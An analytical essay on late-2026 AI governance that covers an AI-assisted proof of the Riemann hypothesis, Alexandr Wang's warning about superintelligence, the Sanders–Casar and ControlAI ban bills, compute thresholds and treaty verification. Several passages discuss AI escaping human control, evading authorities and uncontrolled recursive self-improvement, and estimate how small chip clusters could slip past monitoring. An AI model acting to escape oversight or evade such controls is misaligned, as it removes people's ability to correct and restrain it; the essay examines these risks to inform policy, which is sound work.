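The clearest recent evidence of what AI can do comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. The hypothesis is that the zeros of a particular function (the inputs for which it equals zero) all lie on a single line, apart from some known exceptions. These zeros determine how far the count of prime numbers strays from a standard estimate.

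Alpöge wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, two organisations that support such work, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, certified that the statement and the proof were correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors. By contrast, nobody outside the team had checked a claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, when Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* compared the two claims.

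The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* reports that in early December the institute had not decided whether to pay, because it wrote its rules before anyone expected an AI to do so much of the work. The rules also require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The delay in awarding the prize is not a reason to doubt the proof.

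Alpöge chose the general direction, and Claude outpaced him near the end. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof runs to about 17 million lines, and the Oxford mathematician James Maynard says no human yet fully understands it.

Claude's proof counts against critics who thought such work was beyond machines, and it also bears on control. People used tools they had reason to trust to confirm a result they could not follow, which is roughly what they would have to do with a superintelligence. This worked because mathematicians could state exactly what they wanted proved and check that Claude had proved that statement rather than a similar one. Nobody can express a goal like "make people's lives go well" in Lean, so the proof supports the hope of supervising stronger machines only for tasks that people can specify as precisely as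 a theorem.

### Alexandr Wang's essay

Two days after Alpöge's announcement, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in an essay on X that superintelligence "is arriving". He began with December 2024, when models started to solve the hardest problems in a mathematics contest for American high-school students. He argued that those problems already demanded more raw intelligence than most people's jobs, so the models were held back by a lack of specialised knowledge, context and practical skill. Much of that has since improved. After the Riemann proof, he concluded that the remaining gaps are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" (quoted in Raj, 2026, *Superintelligence is arriving*).

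Wang considers AI research much less demanding than the Riemann hypothesis, and therefore expects models to automate it and improve themselves in superhuman ways. This inference is hasty, because Lean can quickly check a model's proof, whereas an idea for training a better model may need a long and expensive experiment, and success can be hard to measure. Wang's own list of gaps includes experimentation, which is among the things most likely to slow self-improvement. His inference would look much stronger if AI systems began to choose and run large experiments by themselves and produced models clearly better than those planned by people.

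According to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", or of a superintelligence 1,000 times as capable as they are in every field. This is an expert's opinion, not a measurement. It also leaves open whether people could control self-improvement that they constrain, which he doesn't discuss in the passages that drew most attention.

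Wang also criticised colleagues who regard superintelligence as inevitable and think the only problem is making it safe. He called this lazy thinking and said society should not accept a "handover" to AI. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduces a post from the next day in which he added that "this path is not inevitable" and that leadership mattered more than ever. He also said Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had called on all AI companies to devote most of their computing power to serving people rather than to recursive self-improvement.

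Wang's doubts about control support the case for a ban or a slowdown, and his denial that the singularity is inevitable counts against Sutton's advice to embrace what people can't prevent. Wang still hopes for a technology that gives everyone more power over their own lives, so the essay doesn't reject coexistence in general, only the versions in which machines rule kindly.

Critics disagreed about what was wrong with the essay. According to Common Dreams, the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein denied that superintelligence was coming and said the danger was the people who control the technology. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with most of the warning but complained that Wang never said Meta would slow down or that governments should make it do so. The Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* also notes that Wang didn't say whether Meta was on the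 "default path" he wants the industry to leave. Fithian's complaint is fair, because the path is avoidable only if somebody can leave it without the others carrying on, and Wang didn't explain how.

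## Whether a ban or slowdown could be defined and enforced

An AI company has little reason to stop while its rivals carry on, but a law could stop them all at once. Lawmakers would have to define something that nobody has built, and inspectors would have to detect attempts to build it before they succeeded. In September 2026, legislators in the United States and Britain introduced bills that attempt this.

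### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to demand an outright ban.

The definition changed between those dates. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's first summary, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks. Their later announcement, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires the AI to exceed people across most domains. Both versions also cover any AI able to disempower humanity. The change matters because present systems arguably already match people at a broad range of tasks, but it is much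 less clear that they exceed people in most domains.

The bill would also pause work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10^25 operations (single steps of arithmetic). The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems.

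Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve.

### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the British bill, written by the campaign group ControlAI, on 8 September. ControlAI's draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence as any AI system that could seriously damage national security because it can neutralise, displace or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Mondaq (2026) quotes almost the same definition from the bill Sobel introduced.

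| | Sanders–Casar bill | ControlAI's draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superintelligence | Exceeds people in most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity | Could seriously damage national security by defeating or evading public authorities |
| Earlier signs that count | Any of six "precursor" traits | Skill at hacking, manipulation, getting money or making dangerous technology; AI research that people don't direct |
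| Computing power | Pause on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more | No numerical limit, but designated suppliers must record who uses their computing power |
| Duration | Permanent ban; pause until the department is ready | No end date |
| Prison | Up to 20 years | Up to life |
| Companies | Dissolution | A fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |
| Inspection | The new department monitors the most advanced systems at every stage | Inspectors may enter business premises and test the systems |
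| Other countries | Seek agreements and use export controls | Seek a treaty and hold a ministerial meeting every half-year |

ControlAI's draft has more detail on how officials would discover an offence. It would protect whistleblowers and let developers report accidental results without fear of prosecution. A court that convicted a developer would normally order the model destroyed. The draft would also bind the Crown, so its prohibitions would apply to government laboratories as well as companies.

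### Support and prospects

Some people who build AI support the American bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks the result could be either wonderful or disastrous and objects to taking the gamble: "we shouldn't be playing such games". Speaking for himself, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present course.

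The day before the bill was introduced, President Trump told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence." He had just ordered officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* concludes that he didn't know the word had a specific meaning. He was probably rejecting limits on AI in general, which is no better for the bill's prospects.

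Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterm elections, according to Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. The Senate and House versions of the proposed ban, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, were still in committee at the time. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs after the new Congress meets in January 2027. If the ban passed, Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, and he thinks some Republicans might support it.

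In Britain, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back Sobel's bill. The government replied that it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). As of September, the second reading, normally the first debate on a bill's principles, was due on Friday 13 November.

A scheduled date means little for a bill of this kind. Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech introducing a bill, and on Fridays such bills usually come after others that have priority. If time runs out, a single MP can block one by calling out "object". Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that private members' bills very rarely become law. The bill may be more likely to put pressure on ministers than to pass, and Sobel wants AI safety and regulation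 to be part of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

### Testing the definitions on present systems

Besides superintelligence itself, the American bill would ban any system with a trait that "could lead to" it. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) reports that the bill lists six such traits and would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Sanders and Casar had said in their announcement that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw the leading companies' current systems.

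That reading seems right, and it means the pause might never really end. The new department could issue its rules and start granting charters, but a model able to do AI research would still be illegal. Sanders and Casar expect the department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. This one would be hard to remove because much of AI research is writing software, which is also among the most useful things these models do.

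ControlAI's draft would ban AI research by a system that shapes its own aims, designs or methods unless a person has specified or approved them before each important stage. A company could let Claude do most of the work as long as researchers approved each of these stages in advance. It would be a crime if they only checked the results afterwards. However, an employee could approve hundreds of plans a day without reading them. The draft's definition of dangerous skills disregards "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement, but its rule on AI research has no such wording.

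The draft's rules on dangerous skills could also criminalise defensive work. A British firm might train an AI to break into a bank's computers so that the bank could fix the weaknesses. If the training materially improved the AI's ability to break in on its own, the firm could be guilty of helping to develop superintelligence, which would carry a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The draft says that intending to do good is no defence.

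The draft needs these earlier signs because nobody can safely test its main definition. Nobody could show conclusively that a system was able to defeat the army until it did. Defining superintelligence by its power over the state does have the advantage of excluding systems that are superhuman at chess or at reading X-rays. Sanders and Casar's comparison with human ability is easier to test, but a system could beat people at most tasks without being able to overpower anyone.

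ControlAI itself has not settled on one definition. Its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, a separate proposal to let ministers shut down data centres in an emergency, defines superintelligence as AI that can compromise national security, escape human oversight and upend international stability. Legislators can accept some vagueness, since courts routinely interpret words like "reckless". But a vaguely defined crime with a long sentence would probably deter people from lawful work too, and both bills cover reckless conduct as well as deliberate violations.

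### Drawing the line by computing power

A limit on computing power is much easier to apply. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training begins, and so can check whether a system would be legal before building something dangerous. The European Union's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

Existing models have already passed that threshold. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2×10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, and by mid-2025 Epoch had counted more than 30 models above 10^25. A threshold this low is reasonable if the aim is to halt everything at the frontier, as a pause is meant to do, but it can't separate future dangerous systems from products people already use.

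The larger difficulty is that the number keeps losing its meaning. Researchers find ways to get the same results from less computing power, and past progress suggests that the amount needed falls by about two-thirds a year. If that continues, the capability that takes 10^25 operations today will take

10^25 / 3³ ≈ 3.7×10^23

after three years. Suppose staffing the new department took that long. A company could then build something as capable as the systems under the pause while staying 27 times below the limit.

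The cost would fall too. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 4×10^14 operations a second at 40% of its peak speed. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million, and 3.7×10^23 cost about $500,000. A regulator could lower the limit each year to keep up, but would then have to watch universities and small companies as well as a few very large ones.

Another bill in Congress, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), allows for such changes. It starts from a higher threshold, 10^26 operations, but lets the responsible secretary propose a new definition by rule. At a threefold improvement each year, the gap between the two thresholds equals only about two years of progress, so the power to revise the threshold matters more than its initial value.

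A system's capabilities also depend on more than its original training run. A developer can run a finished model for longer on each question, give it better tools, or train a small model on the outputs of a large one. A threshold that counts only the original training run would miss these gains.

### How a treaty could be checked

In November 2025 MIRI's technical governance team published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the American bill's limit. Developers could carry out runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations if they declared them and accepted monitoring. People could keep using existing AI.

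Since the parties would not trust one another, the plan depends on verification. Governments would first find the chips. This is feasible for new chips because few companies can make them, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced designs. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Inspectors would then check what the chips were doing. They could try rerunning samples of a declared job and comparing the results. Intelligence agencies would look for undeclared sites, and whistleblowers could report them.

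The limit of 16 chips makes sense at present because, at the speed given above, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations. But about 290 could do it in 100 days, and companies have sold millions of chips of this class. A site with 290 chips would use about as much electricity as a large office building, so satellites would not reliably find it. The Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, despite American export controls.

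As training becomes more efficient, a banned training run becomes easier to hide. If efficiency triples each year, a capability that now takes 290 chips and 100 days would take only 11 chips for the same time after three years, fewer than people could own without registering them. This is why MIRI also wants to ban research into more efficient training. Without that ban, a limit of 10^24 operations would delay a capability that now takes 10^27 operations by only about six years.

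A ban on this research would be much harder to verify than a register of chips, because a researcher can work out a better training method on a whiteboard. But researchers usually have to test such methods at scale to know whether they work, so a limit on chips would slow the research too. MIRI's plan could plausibly delay superintelligence by years, but it is much less clear that it could delay it for the decades that Yudkowsky and Soares expect to need.

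### If China doesn't stop

The most common objection to a ban is that China would go ahead. Trump has said that Washington must keep its technological lead over China, according to Qazinform's *U.S. lawmakers propose 20-year prison term for banned superintelligent AI development*. Mondaq reports that Britain's Cabinet Office made a similar point about the proposed kill switch, saying that blocking access at home would not prevent people from developing or misusing AI elsewhere.

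Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that superintelligence would threaten every country, wherever it was built. He wants strong countries to ban it at home, make agreements with others, deter any that refuse, and use the West's hold on the chip supply to check compliance.

Whether this answers the objection depends on whether each government thinks it could control a superintelligence. If both think it would escape its makers' control, neither sees an advantage in building one first. Each would prefer that nobody built one and would need only enough evidence that the other had stopped. If either thinks it could control the machine, it will expect winning the race to bring permanent military superiority, so it has a reason to cheat even if the other side complies. Evidence about control therefore affects whether a treaty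 is possible as well as whether it is needed. A convincing demonstration that companies can't control their strongest systems would help the case for a treaty more than better inspection would, and solid evidence that they can would make a treaty harder to reach.

The US government has never made China a serious offer, so it can't know how China would respond, though American politicians often treat refusal as certain. Fisher and Severini's point about inevitability applies here, because each side has a reason to race if it believes the other will. Control over the chip supply provides leverage, but only temporarily, because a country cut off from foreign chips has a strong incentive to make its own.

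Deterrence is the weakest part of Miotti's answer. A threat to attack data centres might restrain a small country, but against a nuclear power it could start the kind of catastrophe the ban is meant to prevent.

The effect of a ban by one country would depend heavily on which country it was. Most of the leading developers are American, so a ban in the United States would remove several of the fastest competitors and give the rest less to copy. A British ban would cover Google DeepMind's work in London, but ControlAI's draft doesn't criminalize activities wholly outside the country, so the company could move that work abroad.

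### Surveillance, concentrated power and lost benefits

Enforcement would intrude on privacy, at first mainly that of companies. ControlAI's draft lets inspectors enter business premises but not private homes, and it limits what officials may do with the information they collect. A register of large data centres is no more oppressive than the rules for nuclear fuel or dangerous chemicals. It would become more oppressive as efficiency improved and the register had to cover smaller groups of chips. A ban on research would also require governments to judge what scientists may study and publish. People can accept monitoring of data centres without accepting control of research, but over a long enough period the monitoring may not work without that control.

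A ban could also concentrate power in whoever enforces it. The officials who decided which companies received charters would have enormous influence over the economy, and large companies could handle the paperwork more easily than small ones. A complete ban on superintelligence has an advantage over licensing here because it gives nobody permission to build the most powerful machine, but only if the government obeys it too. ControlAI's clause on the Crown would make a secret state project illegal, but ministers would have to authorise inspections of their own colleagues.

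A ban would also mean forgoing some of AI's benefits. The texts of the proposed bans cover more than their proponents' descriptions suggest. Miotti says the ban isn't aimed at AI in general, and Sanders and Casar present theirs as a ban on machines that people can't control. But the American bill would outlaw a general system that could speed up both cancer research and AI research because of the second ability, whatever its owners used it for. Specialised medical systems could continue, so the loss depends on how much more the general ones would achieve, which nobody has measured.

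### How earlier technologies fared

Joy cited the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 as a precedent for relinquishment. The convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. Negotiators later drafted a system of inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001.

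The convention still did some good. Most countries stayed out of germ warfare, and no government now defends it openly. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a comparable violation of a treaty on superintelligence could defeat its purpose, since a single successful secret project would be enough to cause the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. AI would be easier to inspect than biological weapons in one way, because training a large model takes many specialised chips, while a laboratory can grow a deadly culture from a tiny sample.

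In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments that combined the DNA of different organisms. Researchers largely complied. About 140 people met the following February at Asilomar in California and agreed on precautions that let most of the work resume, and American authorities issued formal guidelines in 1976. The pause shows that researchers can stop voluntarily when they know what they are waiting for. But the field was small, hardly any industry was behind it, and the pause lasted only months, so Asilomar is a better precedent for a short pause with a clear purpose than for a permanent ban.

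Human cloning is a better precedent for lasting restraint. After scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, many countries banned the cloning of people. There is still no confirmed case of a cloned human, even without a binding worldwide treaty. However, few people want a clone, the procedure would be dangerous for the child, and a country gains no power over its neighbours by permitting cloning.

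In a related case, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, despite a broad scientific consensus against it. A Chinese court sent him to prison, and few have openly followed him. Punishment after the event worked reasonably well because one violation did limited harm.

In these cases restraint lasted where breaking the rule offered little reward, and the Soviet government cheated where it expected a military advantage. The expected military and commercial rewards of superintelligence are larger than any of these, so goodwill would not be enough. Nuclear weapons offer rewards closer to that scale, and inspectors have had some success in controlling them by tracking uranium and plutonium, much as MIRI would track chips. But chips would be harder to control this way, because the computing power needed for a given AI capability falls by two-thirds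 every year, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not.

### Slowing instead of stopping

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the best-known case for pacing on 12 September 2026 in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments then cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match it.

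The first step, outside evaluation, is practical, as METR's stay at Anthropic showed. But evaluators can only report what they find, so a slowdown still depends on the companies. Coordination between companies is harder, because an agreement among competitors to delay their products may break competition law unless the government permits it.

Companies also have a poor record of keeping promises to show restraint. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* says that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to stop or pause if their technology outran their safeguards, but that none has taken meaningful steps to keep that promise. That is a little unfair to OpenAI, which shelved GPT-6.1 Astra later the same month. But the restraint was brief, as Astra's successor was out by 19 November.

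Governments could set the pace of AI development by limiting computing power. Suppose developers now use four times as much computing power each year and use it three times as efficiently, a combined gain of twelvefold. If a law froze training runs at their present size, the gain would fall to threefold. Progress would then double 1.6 times a year instead of 3.6, a little under half the speed. A fixed limit on computing power would therefore slow progress fairly well without stopping it, at least while efficiency improves at its old rate. If AI systems made efficiency improve much faster, the limit would no longer be an effective way to slow progress at the time a slowdown was most needed.

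Restricting data centres would be a cruder way to slow AI. *AI Data Center Moratorium*, a March 2026 bill from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, would halt the construction of new AI data centres, which are hard to hide. Local voters have also begun to restrict them. According to Landes, voters passed about 33 of roughly 45 data-centre measures in the midterms, mostly because they disliked the noise and the electricity bills. Such limits could slow AI, but developers could still improve their methods on existing chips or build abroad.

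The bipartisan FRONTIER Act is milder than any of these. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that it would make developers of the most capable models plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent review. The Act would not slow anyone directly, but the government could learn from these measures when slowing was necessary. It also seems more likely to pass than a ban.

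Miotti objects that slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". That is true only if people learn nothing useful in the extra time. If the risk starts at 20% and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, as in one of Bostrom's examples, a three-year delay lowers it to about 14.6%. If research makes no progress, the delay leaves the risk unchanged but still gives everyone three more years. Miotti's objection is stronger if the leading companies stay on the same course and use the time mainly to make their models more capable, since pacing never requires them to stop.

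To enforce either a pause or a ban, governments would need to know where the AI chips are, have inspectors who understand the systems, and protect employees who report violations. They could start on all of this before agreeing whether to slow AI or stop it, and the work would be easier now than after several more years of falling training costs.
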